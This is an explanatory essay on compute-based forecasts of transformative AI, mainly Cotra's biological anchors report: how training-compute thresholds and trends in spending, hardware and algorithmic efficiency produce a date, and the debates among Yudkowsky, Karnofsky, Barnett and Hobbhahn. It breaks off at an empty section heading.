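# What data could and could not narrow in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

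## How a compute-based forecast turns two quantities into a date

Compute-based forecasting is a method for estimating when artificial intelligence will be powerful enough to transform the world economy. AI models acquire their abilities through training, in which a computer runs a model on a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training generally takes more computation for bigger models and harder tasks. A forecaster therefore estimates the computation needed to train a transformative system and the computation developers will be able to use in each coming year. The forecast date is the year when the computation available reaches the computation required.

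The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a four-part draft report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The "anchors" are biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, from which Cotra estimated the requirement by analogy.

In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra told Daniel Filan that Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had made biologically based forecasts since the 1990s. They estimated the computing power of the brain, projected the fall in hardware prices, and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because someone with a computer as powerful as a brain still has to find the program to run on it. The 2020 report also accounts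 for the computation needed to find that program.

### The threshold

Forecasters measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Because the totals are so large, they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is about 5,000 times as much as GPT-3, or 3.7 OOM more.

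Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave Filan a more exact definition, in which economic growth becomes ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of about 25. Because this definition describes only effects and not the software that produces them, nobody can estimate training compute from it. Cotra therefore narrowed the question to a single trained model, many copies of which would together bring about the transition. The threshold is the number of FLOP it would take to train that model.

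A compute-based forecast estimates when someone could afford to train one general model, which is a proxy for when AI will transform the economy. Several specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, which would make the forecast date too late. The date would be too early if developers could pay for the computation but lacked the data, or the simulated environments in which a model could practise the relevant tasks.

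Forecasts single out computation partly because it has a unit, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard measure, as Epoch AI pointed out in a 2022 visual guide to Cotra's report. The guide also argues from history that researchers had proposed many of the successful deep-learning methods decades earlier, and that these methods became competitive only when enough computing power was available. This is decent evidence that computation has often been the bottleneck, though it does not establish that computation will be the last bottleneck.

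### The rising line

Three trend inputs set how fast the available computation grows. The first two are spending, the money developers put into a training run, and price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar of hardware buys. Their product is physical training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x. Multiplying these gives 5.2x, close to the 5x a year at which the compute for training frontier language models has grown since 2020. The match is a little lucky, since the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023. In orders of magnitude (OOM), the growth rates add, so 0.54 OOM a year from spending plus 0.17 from price-performance makes about 0.7.

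The remaining input is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training computation it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. It improves as researchers find better methods and better data, and each improvement lowers the number of FLOP that a transformative model would need. To keep this threshold from falling every year, Cotra defined it for 2020 algorithms and accounted for later improvements separately.

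Forecasters usually put those improvements on the side of the available computation. Suppose new methods halve the FLOP needed for some capability. A developer with an unchanged budget can now do what would previously have taken twice the computation, so the developer has in effect doubled its supply. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute in just this way, as physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. In full:

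effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain since the base year

Efficiency gains can be drawn as a falling compute threshold or as faster growth in effective compute, and the forecast date is the same. If efficiency has improved a hundredfold, needing a hundredth of the FLOP is equivalent to having a hundred times the effective FLOP.

### Gap divided by growth

Suppose effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year. After *n* years it has multiplied by that factor *n* times over. Setting the result equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives:

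years to the threshold = gap in OOM ÷ log₁₀(annual growth factor)

The gap is the distance, in orders of magnitude, between today's effective compute and the requirement. At growth of 10x a year, the logarithm is 1, and each OOM takes one year. At 2.5x a year the logarithm is about 0.4, and each OOM takes about two and a half years. Some round cases, in years:

| Gap to the threshold | Growth of 2.5x a year | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 10x a year |
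|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3 OOM | 7.5 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 6 OOM | 15 | 8.6 | 6 |
| 12 OOM | 30 | 17 | 12 |

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the forecast in dollars in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report. When he wrote it, training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars. He expected the amount AI labs could spend to grow to $1 trillion and beyond. If it stopped at $1 trillion, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would have to cut the cost by six OOM. The forecast date is when the falling cost meets the growing budget.

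Cotra's model is more elaborate than the formula in two respects. First, growth in effective compute slows over time, because Cotra assumed, for instance, that hardware prices would stop falling after a certain point and that spending could not exceed a set share of the largest economy. Second, the threshold is a probability distribution over many possible values. For any given year, the chance that a transformative model is affordable equals the share of that distribution below the year's effective compute. The forecast is therefore a curve of probabilities by year, with a median date.

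The trend inputs had no such spread. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that price and efficiency trends entered the model as single values with no range around them (point estimates). *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his critique. When the line is a point estimate and the threshold is a distribution, all of the spread in the resulting dates comes from the threshold, however uncertain the line is.

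### What an error in each quantity costs

At a given growth rate, a mistake about the threshold moves the date by the same number of years whether the original wait was three years or thirty. If the true requirement is one OOM higher than a forecaster supposed, the date is one year later at 10x growth a year, or two and a half years later at 2.5x.

An error in the assumed growth rate changes the entire wait proportionally. If a forecaster assumes growth of 2.5x a year when the true rate is 10x, every predicted wait is two and a half times as long as it should be. With a gap of 3 OOM, the forecast is four and a half years late. With a gap of 12 OOM, it is 18 years late. To be 18 years late through an error in the threshold alone, a forecaster assuming 2.5x growth would have to overestimate the requirement by more than 7 OOM, a factor of over ten million.

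Those growth rates are close to real ones. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) re-ran a model descended from Cotra's with effective compute growing about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original interactive version. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws the strong conclusion from a similar comparison that, over about twelve orders of magnitude, the choice among Cotra's assumptions about the length of the tasks a model must learn from hardly matters compared with an error in a compounding growth rate.

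The arithmetic supports only part of this. Cotra told Filan that the model's estimate of the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude (OOM). That range corresponds to 55 years if compute grows 2.5x a year, and 22 years even at 10x, so uncertainty about the requirement can move the date by decades. The requirement can still account for most of a forecast's *spread* while the growth rate accounts for most of its *error*, because a very wide distribution can be centered in roughly the right place while a confident point estimate is badly off. Faster growth also reduces the effect of uncertainty about the requirement, since each OOM then corresponds to fewer years.

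### What "unmeasurable" can mean

Epoch AI called the question of how much compute will be affordable relatively straightforward, because there are trends to extrapolate, and the question of how much compute transformative AI would require "significantly trickier". Calling the requirement unmeasurable, in contrast to the trends, could mean at least three things.

Sometimes a quantity is merely *not yet measured*. Algorithmic efficiency was close to this in 2020. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on it, and she relied mainly on one study of image-recognition models. Collecting more data could, in principle, have produced a better estimate.

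Other quantities are *observable only once the event has happened*. Nobody can record how much computation it took to train a transformative model until someone has trained one. Forecasters would then have to multiply that figure by the algorithmic efficiency gained since 2020 to express it in 2020 terms, because the developer would have used newer algorithms. The developer might also have used more computation than necessary, which would make the figure an upper limit on the requirement.

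Indirect evidence can rule out part of the range for a quantity that no one can observe directly. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, at a cost of around $1 million. In 2020, Cotra reasoned that if so little computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least a model with massive economic impact. Cotra therefore set the probability of a requirement below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, Cotra reduced the probability by less and less as the requirement rose, and above 10²⁷ FLOP made no reduction.

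This correction had little effect on most of the distribution. Of the six estimates Cotra combined to build it, the lowest lost about 30% of its probability, another lost about 10%, and the other four lost less than 5% each. Still, each larger training run that does not transform the economy raises the floor a little, and by more than the increase in raw FLOP alone would, because later runs also use better algorithms. This evidence rules out only low values, so a floor somewhat above 10²⁶ FLOP barely helps distinguish a requirement of 10³⁰ from one of 10⁴⁰. It also depends on developers having made a serious attempt at each scale, since a run with enough compute could still fail for lack of the right training data. Karnofsky's follow-up essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, similarly defends the whole method as a way of setting limits on the date.

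Trends yield a new observation every year. If the growth of training compute slows, researchers will see it within a few model releases and can correct the rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that growth is 4x to 6x a year, so a tenfold increase in physical compute takes between 1.3 and 1.7 years. But forecasters will observe the threshold only once, when it is reached and a forecast is no longer useful.

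Still, the contrast is less sharp than that suggests. A growth rate measured up to 2026 does not show whether growth will continue at that rate until the threshold is reached. Researchers also infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models, often without knowing how much computation each one took. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If efficiency were the only source of growth, one OOM would take more than three years at 2x and about seven months at 50x. Although this trend is based on data, its range is wide enough to move a forecast by many years.

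Since 2020, forecasters have kept using and extending the trend datasets, while several of the later models have dropped the biological anchors. The obvious explanation is that researchers could measure the trends but not the requirement. That explanation holds only if the requirement was the part of the forecast that data could not narrow. Even if it was, that may not be why forecasters kept the datasets and dropped the anchors.

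## 2020 and 2021: the estimate of how much computation would be required

Cotra estimated the requirement in Part 3 of her report, dated July 2020. She made three estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a human brain, each with different assumptions about the training task. She added three rougher estimates based on other biological quantities. She combined all six in a weighted mixture to get the training-requirements distribution, the spread of possible thresholds in her forecast.

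### The formula

Four of the six estimates use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process about as much as a person does in a second, such as three or four words of reading. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must run to yield one useful data point. The last term, *K·P^α*, is the number of data points. *P* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *K* and *α* are constants that describe how the amount of data needed grows with model size. Cotra's central value for *α* was about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

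For *F*, Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the brain performs. As she explained to Filan, the central figure assumes that a synapse, a connection between two neurons, performs one to ten FLOP each time it fires, and fires about once a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. More complicated processing may happen inside neurons, but there are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so this processing would account for most of the total only if it required more than a thousand times as much computation per neuron as a synapse does.

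Cotra then raised the figure by one order of magnitude, to 10¹⁶, because she thought that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones. Eyes, for instance, are more compact than cameras, have more megapixels and take less energy to make. This outweighed the argument for a lower figure, which was that a transformative model need not do everything a brain does.

Cotra derived the parameter count from *F*. She observed that existing networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She judged from human reaction times and reading and speaking speeds that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second. A model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

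### One case worked through

In an example elsewhere in Part 3, Cotra used about 1,700 for *K*. With that value, a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon length.

Cotra divided the possible horizon lengths, from one second to about 32 years, into three classes that each span three orders of magnitude. In the table below, the fourth column is the product of the central values, and the last column is the median that Cotra published.

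| Horizon class | Median horizon | Data points | Product of central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1 year | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

The two columns differ because Cotra combined a full distribution for each quantity instead of multiplying single values, but both show the same pattern. The model and the number of data points are the same in every row, so the difference between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP comes from horizon length. If effective compute grows 2.5x a year, those seven orders of magnitude shift the forecast by almost 18 years.

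### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is the average amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process before one can tell with reasonable confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. The term resembles "task time horizon", a later measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a human. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of horizons back to Cotra and notes that her definition differs from METR's.

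Each prediction by a model that predicts the next word of a text can be checked immediately, so the model's horizon can be about a second. For a model that handles customer service calls, Cotra conservatively used the length of a call, a few minutes. She guessed that the true horizon was much shorter, since much of the training would go into learning to write sensible English. At the other extreme, it might take years to find out whether a decision about running a company was good.

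Cotra's argument that transformative AI might need a long horizon begins with how much practice AI models require. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and GPT-3 on about 3,000 subjective years of reading. A model that transforms the economy would have to learn unfamiliar jobs or fields of research about as quickly as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning procedure by hand, because the standard one, stochastic gradient descent, had not become dramatically more data-efficient in decades of use. She guessed that they would instead use stochastic gradient descent to train a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have done something similar with animals, over generations that lasted months or years. To find out which of two models learns better, developers might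 likewise have to watch each of them learn for months.

Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. A human overseer can reward behaviour that will pay off later, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some long-horizon skills may also be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, in games lasting about 20 minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra expected such methods to work better in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model kept the probabilities of different horizons fixed over time, but she wrote that a more accurate one would shift probability towards short horizons.

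Most tasks combine skills that a model learns over different timescales, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. If 1% of the data has a horizon of one year, the effective horizon is at least three and a half days, even if every other data point takes one second. In another of Cotra's examples, a fraction *q* of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2 and 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8. The compute requirement differs by 5 OOM between these two values, and Cotra had no measurement of *q* to choose between them.

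She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She had first expected long-horizon skills to account for most of the computation used in training, but ended up very unsure. She wrote that differing intuitions about this seemed to explain much of the disagreement about dates among the people she had talked to.

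### Six hypotheses and their weights

The three horizon classes became three of the six hypotheses. The other three are based on the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the human genome, and the computation performed over the course of evolution.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷, later 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
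| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure assumes a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low for a machine. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn. She raised the median by 3 orders of magnitude, an adjustment she described as somewhat arbitrary.

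Cotra estimated the computation done over the course of evolution by multiplying the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by the computation performed per second in all nervous systems. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at once, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She believed that researchers could improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations. But she left the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP, an "easy fudge" meant partly to make up for computation she had not counted.

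The genome hypothesis assumes that a model needs only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, but must learn over horizons of one to 32 years. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might learn to do the same. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the report, points out that a Japanese plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, so genome size is a poor guide to what an organism can do.

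Cotra could also partly check the genome hypothesis. She estimated that a conventional network able to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million to train in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had built one. If the number of parameters in a genome determined the cost, training would have cost under $3 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way, with limited success, which Cotra counted as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. She still gave it 10%, because the genome might indicate how much of the training has to be long-horizon.

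Cotra set the weights largely from the top down. She was about 90% confident that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would be enough. She noted that AlphaStar's training run took less computation than evolution performed in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. She was about 80% confident that the amount in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough. After she chose weights for the four hypotheses that required the least computation, 15% was left for long horizons and 10% for evolution.

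She acknowledged that a reasonable person could choose quite different numbers. The 10% for "more than any of these" could defensibly be 25%, and she could see how someone would put the 80% closer to a third. Using a third would move the middle of the distribution from near the medium-horizon estimate to above the long-horizon one, a shift of more than 3 OOM.

Other changes to the weights make less difference. Alexander dropped the genome hypothesis, gave the other five 20% each, and altered several of the trend inputs. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weaker evidence of a robust forecast than it seems, because he had added weight at both the low and high ends of the computation requirements, and his changes to the trends also partly cancelled out. Alexander was bothered that four of the six hypotheses gave dates within 20 years of 2050, which was also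 roughly what surveys of experts and a public forecasting site had produced. Either several methods had found the right answer, or forecasters were adjusting uncertain numbers towards a date that already sounded reasonable.

### Which ingredients had data behind them

Some inputs had a basis in measurement or theory that horizon length and the weights lacked. Neuroscientists have counted synapses and recorded how often they fire. The number of FLOP per parameter was known for existing networks. Cotra based the exponent *α* on theory and on experiments with real models.

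Even so, data left the brain estimate wide. Carlsmith's likely range, as Alexander reports it, runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Each OOM in *F* moves the requirement by 1.8 OOM, because a model that performs ten times as much computation also has ten times as many parameters, and so needs about six times as much data. Across Carlsmith's range, the requirement changes by about 7 OOM, as much as it does between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians. The best-researched input could therefore move the answer almost as far as the least researched one, although the ends of Carlsmith's range are less likely than the middle.

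GPT-3 had about 10¹¹ parameters, and Cotra's model is some 3,000 times larger. If the curve has to fit models of GPT-3's size, changing the exponent *α* by 0.1 changes the amount of data required for Cotra's model by a factor of only about two. A greater risk is that the scaling law fails for unfamiliar kinds of training. Researchers had measured it on tasks with quick feedback. Cotra assumed that it would also hold when each data point is an attempt to learn a skill over several months, a kind of training nobody had tried.

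Cotra used her own judgement to set the horizon length, the upward shift of the lifetime figure, the extra order of magnitude for human engineering and the six weights. When she invited comments on the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" and said many inputs were not well pinned down. She had concentrated on the model's structure.

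### Where data did cut the range

Observation directly removed part of the distribution only at the low end. Cotra ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The reduction shrank linearly with the logarithm of the requirement, so a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP kept about half its probability.

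The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon one about 10%. The lifetime median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra also gave the lifetime hypothesis less weight because of this loss, which she called almost a factor of two, although a 30% loss is only a factor of about 1.4. Her other reasons for the low weight were that, if the hypothesis were true, investors had mispriced AI companies enormously, and the value that AI adds to the economy could jump directly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions.

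This cut removed little of the overall distribution. At Cotra's final weights, the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses together lost 3.5% of the total probability, and the other four lost at most about another 3%. There was no matching cut at the high end, because nobody can show that 10³⁸ FLOP is more than enough until someone trains a transformative model with less.

### Yudkowsky's objection

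Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thought the whole approach was misconceived. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an invented dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI at the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's forecast failed because of what he had assumed about how much computation human-level AI would require.

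In Yudkowsky's view, when transformative AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power but not the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about the requirement. The one data point from biology is the computation that evolution needed to produce an intelligence, and evolution's methods were very unlike those of engineers. He compared forecasters who rely on it to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

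Yudkowsky supported this with an analogy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that people miss this only because they know so little about how either does it. He added that the first successful design might not have the properties that Cotra's formula describes, and that more anchors and wider ranges would not help because all the estimates share the same mistake.

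### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, published on 23 December 2021, Karnofsky mainly argued that Cotra's report does not depend on developers following the route it describes. If training a brain-sized network at great expense would work, then by the time someone can afford it, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. The estimate is therefore a soft upper limit on the date transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky quoted passages in which Cotra had made this argument herself.

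In his essay on bounding, Karnofsky conceded that the report "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI in one particular way, which they almost certainly will not. He still drew loose limits from it. He put the chance of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. For 2060, he could sympathise with any estimate between 25% and 75%. By then, according to the report's projections, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles.

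Karnofsky answered the 20-watt analogy by listing conditions under which he would want a forecast based on power. For example, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and show insect-like abilities at about the power consumption of an insect. He thought computation had properties of this kind. His answer weakens the analogy considerably, but it also makes the argument depend less on biology. Computation is a useful quantity because AI models have improved as developers used more of it, and the brain provides only a rough idea of scale.

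A route sets an upper limit on the computation required only if it works. Yudkowsky raised this objection, suspecting that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. His guess now looks wrong, since language models have gone far beyond GPT-3, although developers have also changed how they train them and nobody has run exactly the experiment he described. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post returned to the problem of missing data. Written text had given GPT-3 abundant training examples, and nobody knew what would do the same for a transformative model.

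Yudkowsky's position also had a difficulty, which he raised himself in the dialogue. He wanted to claim both that the report's dates were predictably too late and that its estimate was not an upper limit. But the estimate is an upper limit if the method is a valid but inefficient route, and if the method might not work at all, the dates could just as well be too early. He granted that there was "some justice" in this objection and separated his two claims, holding that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, gave very little information about dates, and that he had separate grounds for believing the dates were too late.

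Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether the anchors can supply a most likely date, because an upper limit does not show how far below it the true value lies. Cotra had nevertheless recommended reading her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", in a passage that Karnofsky quoted. She thought that routes requiring less computation made her dates too late, that other considerations made them too early, and that the two roughly balanced, but no data supported that balance. Karnofsky's interpretation claims less than Cotra's median and is easier to defend.

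Karnofsky was more convincing on whether the estimate was worthless. Someone who believed that transformative AI was centuries away, or impossible, would learn from the report that even very expensive ways of building it might become affordable this century. Cotra told Filan that people tended either to expect human-level AI any day, because hardware as powerful as a brain was already cheap, or to put it some 70 years off, and the report gave reasons to take the dates in between seriously. The report had little to offer someone who already expected AI soon, because its only firm evidence against low requirements ended at 10²⁷ FLOP. Karnofsky said that anyone with independent reasons to expect AI soon would find no argument in it for changing their mind.

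His limits were dates, however, and converting an upper limit on FLOP into a date requires projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Karnofsky called the report's projections "very simple" and saw plenty of room to improve them, but he did not expect better ones to change the picture radically. Yudkowsky particularly doubted the assumption that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later found the report's largest error in that assumption.

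## 2020 to 2023: the trend inputs, first guessed and then measured

Cotra projected all three trend inputs to 2100. Each grows exponentially for some decades and then levels off, so each needs a starting level, a growth rate and a ceiling. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, collects Cotra's best guesses for the starting levels and growth rates. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) describes the ceilings.

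| Trend input | Starting level | Rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Price halves every 2.5 years | About 6 OOM of improvement by 2100 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2020 algorithms | Required compute halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis | 1 to 5 OOM of improvement |

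At these rates, price-performance and spending each add 0.12 OOM a year to effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency adds 0.09 to 0.15. The total is 0.33 to 0.39 OOM, or 2.1x to 2.5x growth a year. The three inputs contribute about equally, so a large error in any of them would noticeably change the forecast date.

### Where the guesses came from

In 2020, the most expensive published training run was AlphaStar's, which had cost about $1 million. Cotra guessed that companies had already trained unreleased models with two to eight times as much computation. She thought a $20 million run was quite likely by the end of 2020, and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. A $1 billion run by 2025 fitted a trend OpenAI had described in 2018, and companies such as Google could afford it.

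For later years, Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay. By 2040, a company that expected to build a transformative model could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project, and the final training run might account for between a tenth and a half of that. She settled on $100 billion for the run, which requires spending to double roughly every two years from 2025. Growth would then slow as spending approached 1% of GDP. She based that ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost about 0.5% of US GDP for four years, and doubled the share because she expected AI to be worth more.

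Cotra's hardware rate was a compromise between the trends of two periods. FLOP per dollar had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. The slower trend was more recent, but the faster one had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology. She also listed improvements that could plausibly arrive within about 20 years. More efficient transistors might give a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Slower innovation would let manufacturers spread their research costs over more chips, sell each design for longer and benefit from economies of scale, with each of these three effects giving a factor of 2. Together the factors multiply to 144, equivalent to prices halving every 2.8 years.

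She warned that, of all her quantitative estimates, the hardware forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". Other numbers in the report were far more uncertain in absolute terms, but the chip industry regularly produced detailed technical forecasts, and she had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts. She was distinguishing how uncertain a number is from how easily someone could improve it. Horizon length, for example, was more uncertain than hardware, but no industry published reports on it. Her hardware forecast seemed solid to her until about 2040 and murky after that.

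Cotra spent less time on algorithmic efficiency than on any of the other three main components of her model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown trained newer image classifiers until they matched AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 this took 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also had evidence from a neighbouring field, where the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

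Cotra then lengthened these times because research groups can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody can directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model that does not yet exist. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as saying that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would find it more reasonable to shorten the times instead. Hadshar infers that Cotra multiplied them by about 1.7. At the resulting rates, the improvement over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied would have been between 4 and 11 times instead of 44.

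### Single numbers beside a wide distribution

Matthew Barnett, who has since worked on several of the trend datasets, raised the main structural objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra's distribution for training requirements gave non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, but she combined it with a single guess for each trend. Her final probabilities therefore left out her uncertainty about the trends, which she had described at length. Barnett thought the true uncertainty about dates was much wider than the published curve showed.

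Cotra's model assigns each compute requirement to a single year, which leaves out uncertainty in how fast effective compute grows. If a requirement is 10 OOM away and effective compute grows 0.36 OOM a year, the wait is 28 years. If the growth rate could be a third lower or higher, the wait could be anywhere from 21 to 42 years.

Barnett also criticized the hardware forecast, putting the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%. One analysis had found that the price of computation halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and chips were approaching physical limits. The criticism also applied to Karnofsky's use of the report to set outer limits on the date. Barnett argued that developers could afford the compute in the most demanding estimates this century mainly because Cotra assumed hardware would improve faster than it recently had. Under the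 conservative assumptions in her sensitivity analysis, they would not come close to affording the compute in the evolution estimate by 2100.

A commenter from the chip industry gave a reason to doubt very long extrapolations. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, so at those rates, by about 2080 one would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Another reader answered that factories had also become more productive, which had kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The problem matters most for compute requirements that developers would reach only late in the century.

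Barnett concluded that a corrected forecast would be both wider and later. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, accepted the point about missing uncertainty but argued that including it should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, because adding uncertainty to a distribution thickens the early tail as well as the late one. Kokotajlo was right that adding uncertainty does not by itself favour later dates. In the example above, equal changes to the growth rate delay the date by 14 years or bring it forward by 7, so the late tail stretches further, but early dates become more likely too. Barnett's case for a later median came from his view of hardware.

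Kokotajlo also doubted that view because general trends in computing prices might not apply to AI, where developers were moving to specialised chips, better connections between chips, and numbers stored with fewer digits.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn went further than Barnett in objecting to the point estimates, and wanted distributions that change over time. He expected AI to speed up research on algorithms, which a range around a constant rate would not capture. He also thought Cotra's inputs omitted progress in compilers and software libraries, which help developers get more out of the same chips.

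Hobbhahn's best-guess version of the model shortened the halving time for algorithms to 1.3–1.6 years and lengthened the halving time for hardware to 2.8 years. The median moved from about 2052 to about 2036. He had also lowered the estimate of how much computation a transformative model performs and changed the weights of the hypotheses, so the 16-year shift is not due to the trends alone. He still used point estimates and allowed for the missing uncertainty by hand, in a separate personal forecast with a wider spread.

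### The first datasets

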